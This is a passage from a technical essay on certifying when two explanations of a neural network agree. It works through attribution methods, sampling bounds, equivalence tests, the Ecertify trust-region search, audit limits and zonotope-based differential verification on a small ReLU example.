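Gradient matching is the squared distance between the gradients of f and g. A linear g has a constant gradient, and the mean of a set of vectors is the constant with the smallest average squared distance from them. The best g therefore has the average gradient of f as its weights, and SmoothGrad computes this average. For integrated gradients, differentiating with respect to the scaling factors brings in the extra x_i. All features must share one scaling factor, as in the table, although the proof by Han and colleagues uses a vector of factors. If the factors varied independently, the average would cover the whole rectangle between zero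 and x, and at (0.8, 0.8) it would give (0.575, 0.575) instead of (0.5, 0.5).

The table lets an analyst derive agreement in two ways. The first is to show that two losses have the same minimiser on the same neighbourhood, as with C-LIME and SmoothGrad. C-LIME fits a linear model by least squares with Gaussian noise ξ of variance σ², so its weights are the average of f(x + ξ)·ξ/σ². By Stein's lemma, this equals the average gradient, which is what SmoothGrad computes. The identity holds in expectation, so two finite runs can still differ because of sampling error.

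The other way is to show that f is linear on both neighbourhoods, since each method then recovers the same weights. At (0.4, 0.4), every scaled or partly zeroed copy of the input has s between 0 and 0.8, and N = s throughout that range. The five methods in the table that scale or zero features therefore all give (0.4, 0.4). Gaussian noise can push s above 1, where the gradient is zero. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature, this happens to about 8% of the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad gives 0.92 for each feature while the plain gradient is 1. With a standard deviation of 0.3, SmoothGrad gives 0.65.

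The units have to match too. SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the plain gradient return rates of change, while the other five return contributions. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments whose total return is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The second investment has the higher rate, at 10 against 1.05. But with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes more, at 105,000 dollars against 10,000. Both answers are right, and multiplying the rates by the inputs gives the contributions.

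Where f is not linear on one of the neighbourhoods, two methods can separate, as they do for N when s exceeds 1:

| Method | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, ε-LRP | (0.4, 0.4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| KernelSHAP (Shapley values) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Occlusion | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0) |

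Attribution methods that use different neighbourhoods can still agree. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients give the same attributions at (0.8, 0.8) because both methods are complete and the two features play identical roles there. At (1.2, 0.4) the features no longer play identical roles, and the attributions differ by 0.05.

According to Han and colleagues, DeepLIFT and LRP fall outside local function approximation because they can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. For example, the nested function above can also be written as c + ReLU(x2 − 1 − c), where c = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2). At (3, 2), DeepLIFT gives (1.5, 1.5) for the nested version and (1.8, 1.2) for the other. ε-LRP does not have this problem in pure ReLU networks, where it equals gradient × input and so depends only on the function.

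### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation from a limited class can be good everywhere. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any model in the class achieves over the whole input domain. If an explanation g from the class fits f to within some small loss on one neighbourhood of x, then there is another neighbourhood of x on which the largest loss of g is at least d.

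The proof constructs the new neighbourhood as the straight line from x to the input in the domain where g has its largest loss. The largest loss on this line is therefore g's largest loss over the whole domain, which is at least d because d is the smallest maximum loss that any member of the class can achieve. The proof assumes that a worst input exists and that the line stays inside the domain. If f itself belongs to the class, d is 0 and the theorem's lower bound on the loss is trivial.

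Suppose the domain is the square where x1 and x2 run from 0 to 1, the class is linear models with an intercept, and the loss is the absolute error. The best such model of N is 0.5s + 0.25, which is off by 0.25 at s = 0, 1 and 2, so d is 0.25. Surrogate A = s fits N perfectly around (0.4, 0.4), but its largest error is 1, at (1, 1), well above the guaranteed 0.25.

The new neighbourhood may extend far from x, so the theorem does not show that an explanation fails near x. The theorem also covers the fidelity of only one explanation, so to derive disagreement from it, an analyst needs a second explanation known to be accurate where g fails, as B is at (1, 1).

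Han and colleagues used seven of the methods to rank the input features of a network that predicts national life expectancy, then perturbed the features that each method ranked least important. If a ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. Methods that scale or zero features did best when the perturbation set features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when it added Gaussian noise. The perturbation used in a fidelity test can therefore determine which method scores best, so a certificate that cites such a test should specify the perturbation.

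### Sharing out interactions

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, explain the differences between methods in another way. They split the network's output into independent effects, each due to one feature, and interaction effects, which need several features together. They show that fourteen attribution methods are different ways of dividing these effects among the features.

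For N at (0.8, 0.8), restoring either feature alone from zero raises the output by 0.8, and restoring both raises it by 1. The independent effects are 0.8 each, so the interaction is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Occlusion adds the whole interaction to each feature's independent effect, giving 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 each, while Shapley values add half of it to each, giving 0.5 each. At (1.2, 0.4), the independent effects are 1 and 0.4 and the interaction is −0.4, and the same calculations give the other entries for these methods in the table.

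Integrated gradients divides each interaction term among its features in proportion to their powers. At (1, 1), the term x1²·x2 equals 1, and integrated gradients gives 2/3 of it to x1 and 1/3 to x2, whereas Shapley values give each 1/2. Another conditional identity follows for polynomials when both methods use a baseline of zero. The methods agree if all the features within each interaction term have the same power, as in x1·x2. Both methods satisfy the three principles that Deng and colleagues propose for a faithful attribution, so the principles don't determine which method to use when the two differ.

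The theory rests on Taylor expansions, which ReLU networks do not have at their kinks. Deng and colleagues reply that softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, can provide insight into ReLU networks, but this only partly resolves the problem. Between s = 0 and s = 1, every derivative of N is the same as that of A, so a Taylor expansion there gives s and predicts 1.6 at (0.8, 0.8), where N is 1. The derivatives of a smoothed N do reflect the kink, but the closer the smoothed version is to ReLU, the less far its Taylor series converges beyond the nearest kink. This limitation does not affect the calculations for occlusion and Shapley values, because they need only outputs on masked inputs. Deng and colleagues prove that, where the expansion is valid, the interaction effects defined by derivatives equal those defined by masking. Their numerical check used polynomials and sigmoid networks, and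 the errors for seven methods were below 3%.

The 2023 scheme expands f at the baseline, but its formula for gradient × input uses the gradient at x. For x1²·x2 with a zero baseline, the gradient at the baseline is (0, 0), while gradient × input at (1, 1) gives (2, 1). An earlier version of the theory, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), expands f at the input itself, which suits gradient × input better. The 2023 scheme gives DeepLIFT the same formula as integrated gradients, but the proof covers only one step between adjacent layers. The nested function shows that the two methods can still differ over a whole network.

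### When an attribution carries information

Even a proved identity between two attributions may reveal little about the network. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what someone learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. Suppose this person knows that f belongs to some class of functions. The prediction at x rules out every function in the class with a different value there, and the explanation rules out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if ruling out these additional functions lowers the Rademacher complexity of those that remain, a standard measure of how well functions in a class can fit random labels at randomly drawn points.

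By this criterion, the gradient at x is never informative if f is known only to be differentiable and bounded. The proof takes a function that fits the random labels as well as possible and bends it in a tiny region around x to give it the required gradient at x. The region can be small enough to miss all the labelled points, so the fit does not change. The same holds if f is known to be within a small distance of a linear function, as A was with its added ripple.

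Gradients become informative if their size and rate of change both have known limits; a limit on size alone isn't enough. An explanation can instead come with a guarantee that it varies slowly within some distance of x. For N at (0.4, 0.4), the nearest kink is about 0.14 away. Knowing that the gradient is (1, 1) everywhere within that radius, and that the output at (0.4, 0.4) is 0.8, determines N completely there. The gradient at (0.4, 0.4) alone gives no certain information about any other input.

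SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP, averages over much of the input space, but its attributions are still uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. They are informative for trees of limited depth when the complexity measure uses enough points. Günther and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients is informative, and suggest that it might behave differently because its path crosses larger regions. With two or more features, however, randomly drawn points almost never fall on that path, so a similar proof may be possible.

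Günther and colleagues argue that explanations which are each uninformative remain uninformative when combined, so collecting more attributions doesn't help. An analyst who finds that two gradient-based methods agree at a thousand inputs has therefore learned nothing about the network at other inputs, unless something else limits how sharply the network's function can curve.

One could object that a local explanation only has to account for one decision, not help anyone reconstruct the function. Günther and colleagues answer that all practical methods probe the function at other inputs, so their explanations inevitably restrict what the function can be, and that a method cannot be judged from isolated cases. This reply is convincing for a certificate whose regime extends beyond the tested inputs. The objection still stands if the regime is a single input, because the certificate does not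 cover any others. The results also do not establish how much information is enough. Gradients are informative in this sense under any finite limit on how fast they change, even one so loose that the attribution has no practical use.

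## Testing agreement on samples and estimating how far it extends

When the definitions of two explanations don't show whether they agree, an analyst can run both on a sample of inputs and count the inputs where they differ by more than the tolerance. What the analyst can conclude from this count depends on how the inputs were chosen.

### Samples without a disagreement

Suppose the regime is a fixed distribution, such as the loan applications that a bank receives in a year, and two surrogates disagree on an unknown share p of them. A random application shows agreement with probability 1 − p, so n independent applications all show agreement with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises, so a clean sample, one with no disagreements, is evidence against large values of p. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean sample would have a probability of exactly 5%:

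(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 300 agreeing samples, the bound is 0.99%. For a bound of 0.1%, the number of agreeing samples n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which rounds up to 2,995. The bound is approximately 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

The 95% describes the test, not any particular pair of surrogates. Suppose an analyst tests only pairs that disagree on 2% of inputs, with 300 samples each. About one pair in 430 will pass, so the test rarely makes a mistake, but every certificate the analyst issues will be false.

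A sample with a few disagreements still supports a bound on the disagreement rate. If the surrogates disagree on one application out of 300, the 95% upper bound is about 1.6%. Bounding the rate at 1% takes 299 samples with no disagreements, or 473 with one. But a single disagreement disproves the claim that the surrogates agree on every input in the regime, so the certificate can then only bound the rate.

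Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) apply the same bound to attributions in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They reduce each attribution to the set of features it ranks highest, and count two attributions as agreeing if the network predicts the same class from either set alone. Their algorithm takes one attribution's set, adds at most r random features, and records how often the prediction stays the same. In one example, LIME selects parts of a photograph, and the network labels those parts as a loggerhead turtle. Adding three more features changes the label to coral reef.

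If none of the sampled additions changes the prediction, the binomial bound applies. Jin and colleagues estimate the rate of changed predictions with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any rate and needs 18,445 samples to get within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Even when no sampled addition changes the prediction, their theorem only limits the share of all additions that do, so rare exceptions remain possible. They nevertheless describe such a sample as certifying "hard" stability, which requires that no addition change the prediction.

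These calculations all assume that the analyst draws every input independently from the distribution named in the certificate. Jin and colleagues can ensure this because a program generates their perturbations, but field data may not meet the assumption. If 300 applications come from 30 employers, and the ten applicants from each employer are nearly identical, the sample gives about as much information as 30 independent observations, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. The bound also doesn't apply to next year's applications if their distribution has changed.

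### Testing the average difference

A t-test looks for evidence that the average difference is not zero. Many analysts would use one to test a claim about that average, but a non-significant result does not establish agreement, because the sample may be too small. Treating such a result as evidence of no difference is a common mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost all of which based this conclusion on a non-significant result.

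Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the average difference is at least as large as the tolerance, and the data have to reject it. The simplest version consists of two one-sided tests. If M is the mean of n paired differences and SD is their standard deviation, the test statistics are

t_L = (M + ε) / (SD/√n) and t_U = (M − ε) / (SD/√n).

A large t_L is evidence that the true average lies above −ε, and a very negative t_U is evidence that it lies below ε. The analyst declares equivalence only if both tests reject at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the average lies between −ε and ε.

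The 20 inputs used earlier to compare A and B make a good example. The difference was 0 on 17 of them and 0.1, 0.2 and 1 on the others, so the mean is 0.065 and the standard deviation is 0.225. With a tolerance of 0.1, the results are:

| Null hypothesis | t | p-value | Rejected at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average is 0 (usual test) | 1.29 | 0.21 | No |
| The average is −0.1 or less | 3.27 | 0.002 | Yes |
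| The average is 0.1 or more | −0.69 | 0.25 | No |

The usual test finds no difference, but the equivalence test doesn't establish equivalence either. The 90% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.15, so the data are compatible both with an average of zero and with one above the tolerance. Lakens calls this outcome undetermined. The usual test missed a real difference, though. Algebra shows that A − B is never negative, so a single positive value in the sample shows that the average isn't zero.

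If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, about 115 inputs would be enough to bring the upper end of the interval below 0.1. The usual test would then also reject an average of zero, with t at about 3. The two results are compatible because an average of 0.065 is different from zero and within the tolerance.

Equivalence tests can miss disagreement between explanations because positive and negative differences can cancel. If one surrogate's output is 1 higher than another's on half the inputs and 1 lower on the rest, the average difference is zero. A certificate of agreement should therefore use absolute differences, for which only the upper test matters.

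The t-test also assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when most differences are zero and a few are large. If the analyst had stopped after the 17 matching inputs, the standard deviation would have been zero and the test would have passed at any positive tolerance. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the normality assumption if the differences have a known range. On the square where x1 and x2 run from 0 to 1, A and B differ by at most 1, so with 95% confidence the true average is at most the sample mean plus √(ln 20 / (2n)), where n is the number of inputs. For the 20 inputs, this only shows that the true average is at most 0.34. With a sample mean of 0.065, the analyst would need 1,223 inputs to show that the true average is below 0.1.

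Lakens recommends fixing the tolerance before collecting data. Otherwise, an analyst could look at the interval above, choose a tolerance of 0.16, and pass the test without learning anything new about A and B.

### What a clean sample can miss

On the square where x1 and x2 run from 0 to 0.6, A and B differ only where s exceeds 1. That region is a triangle in the top right corner with two sides of length 0.2. Its area is 0.02 out of 0.36, or 5.6% of the square. The difference between A and B reaches 0.2 at the corner. Fifty points drawn uniformly from the square all miss the triangle with probability (1 − 0.0556)^50, or about 5.7%.

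If 50 draws show no disagreement, the binomial upper bound on the disagreement rate is 5.8%. A certificate stating that bound would be true, but one stating that A and B agree throughout the square would be false. A tolerance of 0.1 makes this error more likely, because A and B then disagree on only 1.4% of the square, and 50 draws miss that part about half the time.

### Searching for the largest region

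An analyst with no regime in mind may want to know how far agreement extends around a particular input. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) explains that a simple surrogate can be more accurate on a smaller region. A smaller region also makes the surrogate less useful, so the goal is to find the largest region on which it remains accurate enough.

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, propose a search called Ecertify that needs only the network's outputs. It starts from an input x0 and an explanation e computed there. The fidelity of e at any other input x is 1 − |g(x) − e(x)|, where g is the network. Ecertify aims to find the largest w for which fidelity stays at or above a threshold θ throughout the hypercube of half-width w centered on x0.

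Take the network N, the surrogate A and the input (0.3, 0.3), and require exact fidelity, so θ is 1. The correct half-width is 0.2, because s reaches 1 at the corner (0.5, 0.5). The search might go as follows:

1. It samples the square with half-width 0.15. Every fidelity is 1, so the square passes and the half-width doubles to 0.3, which gives the square from 0 to 0.6.
2. It samples only the frame between the two squares, since the inner one has already passed. The triangle where A is wrong takes up 7.4% of this frame, so 50 uniform draws miss it with probability 2.1%.
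3. Suppose a draw lands on (0.55, 0.5), where A is wrong. This point is 0.25 from x0 along one feature and 0.2 along the other. Ecertify takes the smallest of these offsets that exceeds the last passing half-width, here 0.2, as its new upper limit. It then tries 0.175, halfway between 0.15 and 0.2.
4. That passes, so it tries the midpoint of 0.175 and 0.2, and continues towards 0.2. After a fixed number of attempts, it returns the largest half-width that passed.

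The upper limit in step 3 is cautious. The point (0.55, 0.5) rules out only squares that contain it, which have half-widths of at least 0.25.

Ecertify can allocate its Q queries for each region in three ways. The uniform strategy draws them all at random. The incremental strategy divides them into rounds, so 1,000 queries become nine rounds of about 100. It first samples 50 points around each of two random centres, then 25 around each of four, and so on. The adaptive strategy samples more heavily around centres where fidelity looks lowest. In a round with 16 centres, it samples one point around each, then three around each of the eight with the lowest fidelity, six around each of the lowest four, and 12 around each of the last two.

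### How reliable the search is

For the uniform strategy, the chance of missing low fidelity follows from the same reasoning as the binomial bound. Let f* be the lowest fidelity in the region, and let F be the share of the region where fidelity is within some chosen margin of f*. One query misses this part with probability 1 − F, and all Q queries miss it with probability (1 − F)^Q, which is at most exp(−Q·F). The lowest sampled fidelity is therefore within the margin of f* with probability at least

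1 − exp(−Q·F).

In the frame from step 2, f* is 0.8. With a margin just under 0.2, F is approximately the triangle's share, 7.4%. 50 queries then give a bound of 97.5%.

F is unknown in practice because it depends on f* and on how much of the region has fidelity close to f*, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate the distribution of fidelity from the sampled values. For f* they substitute either the lowest sampled fidelity or the threshold θ, which they describe as the conservative choice, though it is conservative only if the region meets the threshold. If all 50 queries miss the triangle, every sampled fidelity is 1, which is also the value of θ. Either substitute then gives an estimate of 1 for F, and the estimated bound is practically 100% even though the region violates the threshold.

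They also offer a bound from extreme value theory, which uses the gap between the two lowest sampled fidelities and holds only as Q grows without limit. In a test with 10,000 features and 10,000 uniform queries, this bound was 0.07, while the bound with an estimated F was 1.000. An analyst who wants to avoid both estimates can report the binomial bound for the uniform strategy, which limits the violating share of a region to about 3/Q after Q queries without a violation, whatever F is.

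### What the experiments found

The main synthetic test used a network that, near the origin, returns the sum of its d inputs, and an explanation that returns 0.75 times that sum. The error is a quarter of the sum, which is largest at the corner of the hypercube. With a threshold of 0.75, the correct half-width is therefore 1/d. Dhurandhar and colleagues compared their strategies with an existing optimisation toolbox that they adapted to the task. With 10,000 queries per region, the average half-widths over ten runs were:

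| Features | Correct | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive | Toolbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000089 | 0.000091 | 0.000094 | 0.000093 |

With 10,000 features, the uniform strategy took about 5 seconds, the adaptive one 88 seconds and the toolbox 73 minutes. Results were less reliable with small query budgets. With ten features and ten queries, the adaptive strategy returned 0.142 on average and the toolbox 0.3, both above the correct value of 0.1.

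The accuracy in high dimensions is better than uniform sampling can explain. With 100 features, a hypercube of half-width 0.02 is twice as wide as it should be. A query there reveals a violation only if its 100 random offsets add up to more than 1 or less than −1. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.12, so 10,000 uniform queries will almost certainly miss every violation.

The rule in step 3 plausibly explains this, because it sets the upper limit to the smallest offset of a violating point. If the search starts from a half-width of 1, a violating point has 100 offsets spread between 0 and 1, and the smallest averages about 1/101, which happens to be close to the correct 1/100. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the largest or the mean offset instead, the search overestimated the half-width in high dimensions, which fits this explanation. The method may therefore be less accurate for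 networks where the correct half-width is not close to 1/d.

On real data nobody knows the correct half-width, so the paper could only compare the methods with each other. In most cases they converged on roughly the same value. The tests covered LIME and SHAP explanations of image classifiers and of tree ensembles trained on tabular data. LIME's regions were typically much larger than SHAP's. SHAP usually matched the model exactly at x0, but its fidelity fell off sooner. In one case from HELOC, a dataset of credit applications with 23 features, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at x0, so LIME had no region.

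Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested whether a certified explanation is more similar to the explanations of inputs inside its region than to those of inputs outside it. For 22 HELOC applications, they compared the certified LIME explanation with new LIME explanations of other applications. The five most important features overlapped modestly more for applications inside the region, by 85% on average compared with 77% for those outside.

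### Adapting the search to two surrogates

Ecertify compares an explanation with a network. Dhurandhar and colleagues do not use it to compare two explanations, but a simple adaptation can do this by replacing the fidelity measure with 1 − |A(x) − B(x)| and setting the threshold to 1 − ε. The search and the derivation of the bound still apply because they use only the measure's values. For two attribution methods, the measure could be 1 minus the L∞ distance between their attributions at x, but the analyst would then have to compute both attributions for every query.

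Around (0.3, 0.3), the correct answer for the adapted search is still 0.2, because B equals N wherever s is at least 0. Around (0.1, 0.1), A and B agree exactly up to a half-width of 0.4, but A matches N only up to 0.1, because s becomes negative beyond that. Mistaking the region of agreement for the region of fidelity to N would overstate the half-width by a factor of four.

Alternatively, the analyst can run the original search once for each surrogate and keep the smaller hypercube. With a threshold of 0.75, each surrogate is within 0.25 of the network in that hypercube, so the two surrogates are within 0.5 of each other. This tolerance is loose, but the certificate covers fidelity to the network as well as agreement. If each search has a 5% chance of error, the combined claim has at most a 10% chance of error by the union bound.

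*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) also combines two certificates by intersecting their regions, one for the model's predictions and one for the fidelity of its explanations. It calls inputs silent failures when the prediction certificate holds but the explanation is no longer faithful. For deep networks, it proposes smoothing the explanation with random noise, which limits how quickly the explanation can change between nearby inputs. Jin and colleagues point out a drawback of smoothing classifiers, which is that the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original. Likewise, a guarantee for a smoothed explanation does not apply to the original explanation.

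### Choosing the regime after seeing the results

The 5% error probability in a binomial bound assumes that the analyst chose the regime before seeing the results. Suppose a bank has 20 branches, and two surrogates disagree on 1% of the applicants at each one. An analyst tests 299 applicants per branch and reports a disagreement rate below 1% for any branch where the sample shows no disagreements. Each branch has just under a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If the certificate mentions only the branch that passed, its reader can't tell that the analyst tested 20.

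The union bound lets the analyst keep the overall error at 5% by testing each of the 20 branches at 0.25%, which takes 597 clean samples per branch instead of 299. The increase is moderate because the required sample size per branch grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That number has to include every regime the analyst would have been willing to report.

The same correction works for Ecertify with uniform sampling. In the experiments, Ecertify tests up to ten regions, choosing each based on earlier results but testing it with fresh queries. An analyst who allows a 0.5% chance of error per region needs 528 queries without a violation in each region to limit its violating share to 1%. The final hypercube consists of the regions that passed, so its violating share is also at most 1%.

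The analyst doesn't need to correct for multiple testing if they list the candidate regimes in advance, test them in that order, and stop at the first failure. They can then issue a false certificate only if the earliest regime on the list with too high a disagreement rate passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%. The doubling phase of Ecertify follows this procedure, but the halving phase does not, because it continues after a failure.

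Other searches have no finite list of candidates. Suppose an analyst samples inputs from the square where both coordinates run from 0 to 1, then reports the largest square with a corner at the origin that contains no sampled disagreement between A and B. Exact agreement extends only to the square with sides of 0.5. The reported square is always larger than this, because its edge stops at a sampled disagreement and every disagreement has at least one coordinate above 0.5. The analyst can instead choose the regime on one sample and test it on another. The ordinary bound then applies to the second sample, however the regime was chosen.

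### When few inputs fall inside the regime

An analyst who can run both explanations on any input in the regime can easily draw a fresh sample, but an outside auditor may have only a set of real cases. Suppose the auditor splits 600 applications in half and uses one half to choose a regime that covers 20% of applicants. About 60 applications in the other half can then test it. Even if the explanations agree on all of them, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is still 4.9%.

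Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study this situation for the fidelity of a classifier's explanations. In their framework, each explanation consists of a region around an input and a simple classifier for that region. An explanation's local loss is the share of inputs in its region that the simple classifier and the model classify differently. The auditor receives a random sample of inputs, with the model's decisions and the explanations, and has to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above a chosen threshold. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs more data as the regions shrink, because several of the sampled inputs must fall in the same region.

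They note that in high-dimensional applications the regions are often exponentially small in the number of features. For example, if a region restricts each of 23 independent features to a range that covers half of all applicants, only one applicant in 8.4 million falls inside, and collecting 299 of them would take about 2.5 billion applications. Dhurandhar and colleagues ran into the same problem with HELOC, which has fewer than 7,000 training records. They counted a record as covered by a region if the top 60% of its features, as ranked by LIME, fell inside. When the threshold was 80%, the regions covered almost no other records. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) gives further theoretical support for this negative result for explanations that assign a constant prediction to a whole region.

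For linear explanations, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds for each fixed input, not just on average over random inputs. An auditor cannot check such a guarantee from decisions and explanations alone if no other input falls in the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing explanations in such settings requires a third party with more access to the model, possibly to its full specification and parameters.

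## Proving agreement for every input in a region

An analyst who has the full specification of both functions can use a verifier instead of sampling. The verifier can use the weights to bound the difference between the functions over a whole region, including the corners that random draws tend to miss. A proof has no error probability, but the verifier may fail to find a proof.

### Bounding a network over a region

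A verifier replaces each number in a network's computation with a range that is certain to contain it. The simplest version is interval arithmetic. On the square where x1 and x2 run from 0 to 0.6, s lies between 0 and 1.2, so s − 1 lies between −1 and 0.2.

If a ReLU unit's argument is never negative in the region, the unit passes it through unchanged, and if the argument is never positive, the unit outputs 0. In both cases the unit is stable and behaves like a linear function. If the argument's range includes both positive and negative values, the unit is unstable. ReLU(s − 1) is unstable on this square, and its output lies between 0 and 0.2.

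Interval arithmetic finds a lower bound for B = s − ReLU(s − 1) by subtracting the largest value of the second term from the smallest value of the first, and an upper bound by subtracting the smallest value of the second from the largest value of the first. This gives a range from −0.2 to 1.2, while the true range of B is 0 to 1. The lower bound is too low because it combines s = 0 with ReLU(s − 1) = 0.2, which requires s = 1.2. The computed range still contains every value that B can take. Verification depends on this property, called soundness, which ensures that a bound that is too wide can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one.

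The same looseness affects the comparison with A, which lies between 0 and 1.2. Subtracting B's range from A's gives a range of −1.2 to 1.4 for A − B. Simplifying before bounding gives A − B = ReLU(s − 1), which lies between 0 and 0.2. The difference reaches 0.2 at (0.6, 0.6), so this bound is exact. It proves that A and B agree within 0.2, whereas bounding them separately proves agreement only within 1.4.

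### One query for two functions

Most verifiers accept a single network, so an analyst who wants to compare two functions has to join them. The joined network, called a product network, feeds one input x to both functions and subtracts their outputs in a final layer:

P(x) = A(x) − B(x).

A and B are ε-equivalent on R exactly when P stays between −ε and ε throughout R. The verifier searches R for an input where P is above ε or below −ε. If it proves that none exists, A and B are ε-equivalent on R. For Top-1 equivalence, it searches for an input where one function ranks some class k first and the other scores another class j higher than k.

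The two functions must receive the same input. If each could receive a different point of the square, the query would compare A at (0.6, 0.6) with B at (0, 0) and report a gap of 1.2, which does not measure how they differ on the same input.

The product network represents the comparison exactly, but a verifier may still compute loose bounds on it because the network's two halves are combined only in the last layer. Teuber and colleagues report that early work on equivalence found this approach inefficient, since approximation errors accumulate separately in each half, but that a 2024 study challenged this view. Their tool, VeryDiff, tracks the difference between the networks through every layer.

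### Tracking the difference layer by layer

This approach is called differential verification. Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced it in 2020 with the tool ReluDiff and improved it the same year in NeuroDiff. At every layer, their method bounds the difference between the two networks above and below by linear functions of the input. VeryDiff uses zonotopes instead.

A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. On the square from 0 to 0.6, x1 = 0.3 + 0.3e1 and x2 = 0.3 + 0.3e2, so

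s = 0.6 + 0.3e1 + 0.3e2.

The range of s is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, which is again 0 to 1.2. The zonotope also records how s depends on the inputs, so subtracting s from itself gives exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic gives −1.2 to 1.2.

Weighted sums and biases, which together make up an affine step, transform a zonotope exactly. An unstable ReLU requires an approximation. Suppose its argument z runs from −l to u, with l and u both positive, and let λ = u/(u + l). Then ReLU(z) always lies between λz and λz + λl. The zonotope takes the middle of this band and adds a new variable to cover its width. For z = s − 1, l is 1, u is 0.2 and λ is 1/6, so

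ReLU(s − 1) = (s − 1)/6 + 1/12 + e3/12.

This ranges from −1/6 to 0.2. A − B has the same range because s cancels, so ordinary zonotopes already give the exact maximum difference of 0.2.

They do worse when both functions contain unstable units. On this square s is never negative, so the network N and the surrogate B are equal everywhere, and both contain ReLU(s − 1). If a verifier processes N and B separately, it adds e3 for one and e4 for the other without recording that both variables stand for the same error. Subtracting then leaves (e3 − e4)/12, which ranges from −1/6 to 1/6 although the true difference is 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with two identical copies of a small network. Separate zonotopes allow a difference between −1 and 1, while a differential zonotope proves that it is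 0.

A differential zonotope is a third zonotope that bounds the difference Δ between corresponding units. It starts at 0 because both networks receive the same input. If x and y are the values that enter an affine step in the two networks, then

(W1x + b1) − (W2y + b2) = W1Δ + (W1 − W2)y + (b1 − b2).

The first network's weights transform the existing difference, and new differences arise only where the two networks' weights or biases differ. For nearly identical networks, these new differences are small.

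In a ReLU step, each of the two units can be always negative, always positive or unstable, which makes nine cases. Now let x and y be the arguments of the two units:

| First unit | Second unit | Difference after the ReLU step |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 0 |
| Positive | Positive | Δ |
| Positive | Negative | x |
| Negative | Positive | −y |
| Unstable | Negative | ReLU(x), already approximated |
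| Negative | Unstable | −ReLU(y), already approximated |
| Unstable | Positive | Δ + ReLU(−x), needs a new variable |
| Positive | Unstable | Δ − ReLU(−y), needs a new variable |
| Unstable | Unstable | Between 0 and Δ, needs a new variable |

The last row holds because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers and never moves them further apart. In N and B, the units that compute ReLU(s − 1) receive the same argument, so Δ is 0 both before and after ReLU is applied. A differential zonotope therefore proves in one pass that N and B are equal on the whole square.

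### Splitting the region

When the bound exceeds the tolerance, either the functions differ by more than the tolerance somewhere in the region or the bound is too loose. To find out which, VeryDiff runs both functions on a few candidate inputs. These are the centre of the region and the points where the zonotope allows the largest violation, according to Teuber and colleagues. With a tolerance of 0.1, the candidate for A and B is (0.6, 0.6). The functions differ by 0.2 there, which refutes the claim that they agree within the tolerance.

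If the difference is within the tolerance at every candidate, the verifier splits the region in two and treats each part as a new problem. Suppose the verifier compares N and B using separate zonotopes and a tolerance of 0.1. The bound on the whole square is 0.17. Splitting at x1 = 0.3 proves the claim on the left half, where s is at most 0.9, so ReLU(s − 1) is stable. On the right half, the bound is still 0.16. Three more splits produce five rectangles, all with bounds of at most 0.07, which proves the claim for the whole square.

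With a tolerance of 0, this process would never end. However small the rectangles become, some contain points on both sides of the line s = 1, so the unit is unstable there and the bound is positive. A verifier can avoid this problem by splitting on the unit, with one subproblem for s ≤ 1 and another for s ≥ 1. Both functions are then linear in each subproblem, and their difference is exactly 0. A verifier that can split on every unstable unit is complete, meaning it decides every query given enough time. VeryDiff splits only the ranges of the input features, so it isn't complete.

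Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split on the sign of the difference between corresponding units. This solved more of their 817 test problems than splitting on individual units did. The problems concerned how much one network's output can change between nearby inputs, so the result doesn't show that the method helps as much when comparing two functions. The method is also incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a property that holds.

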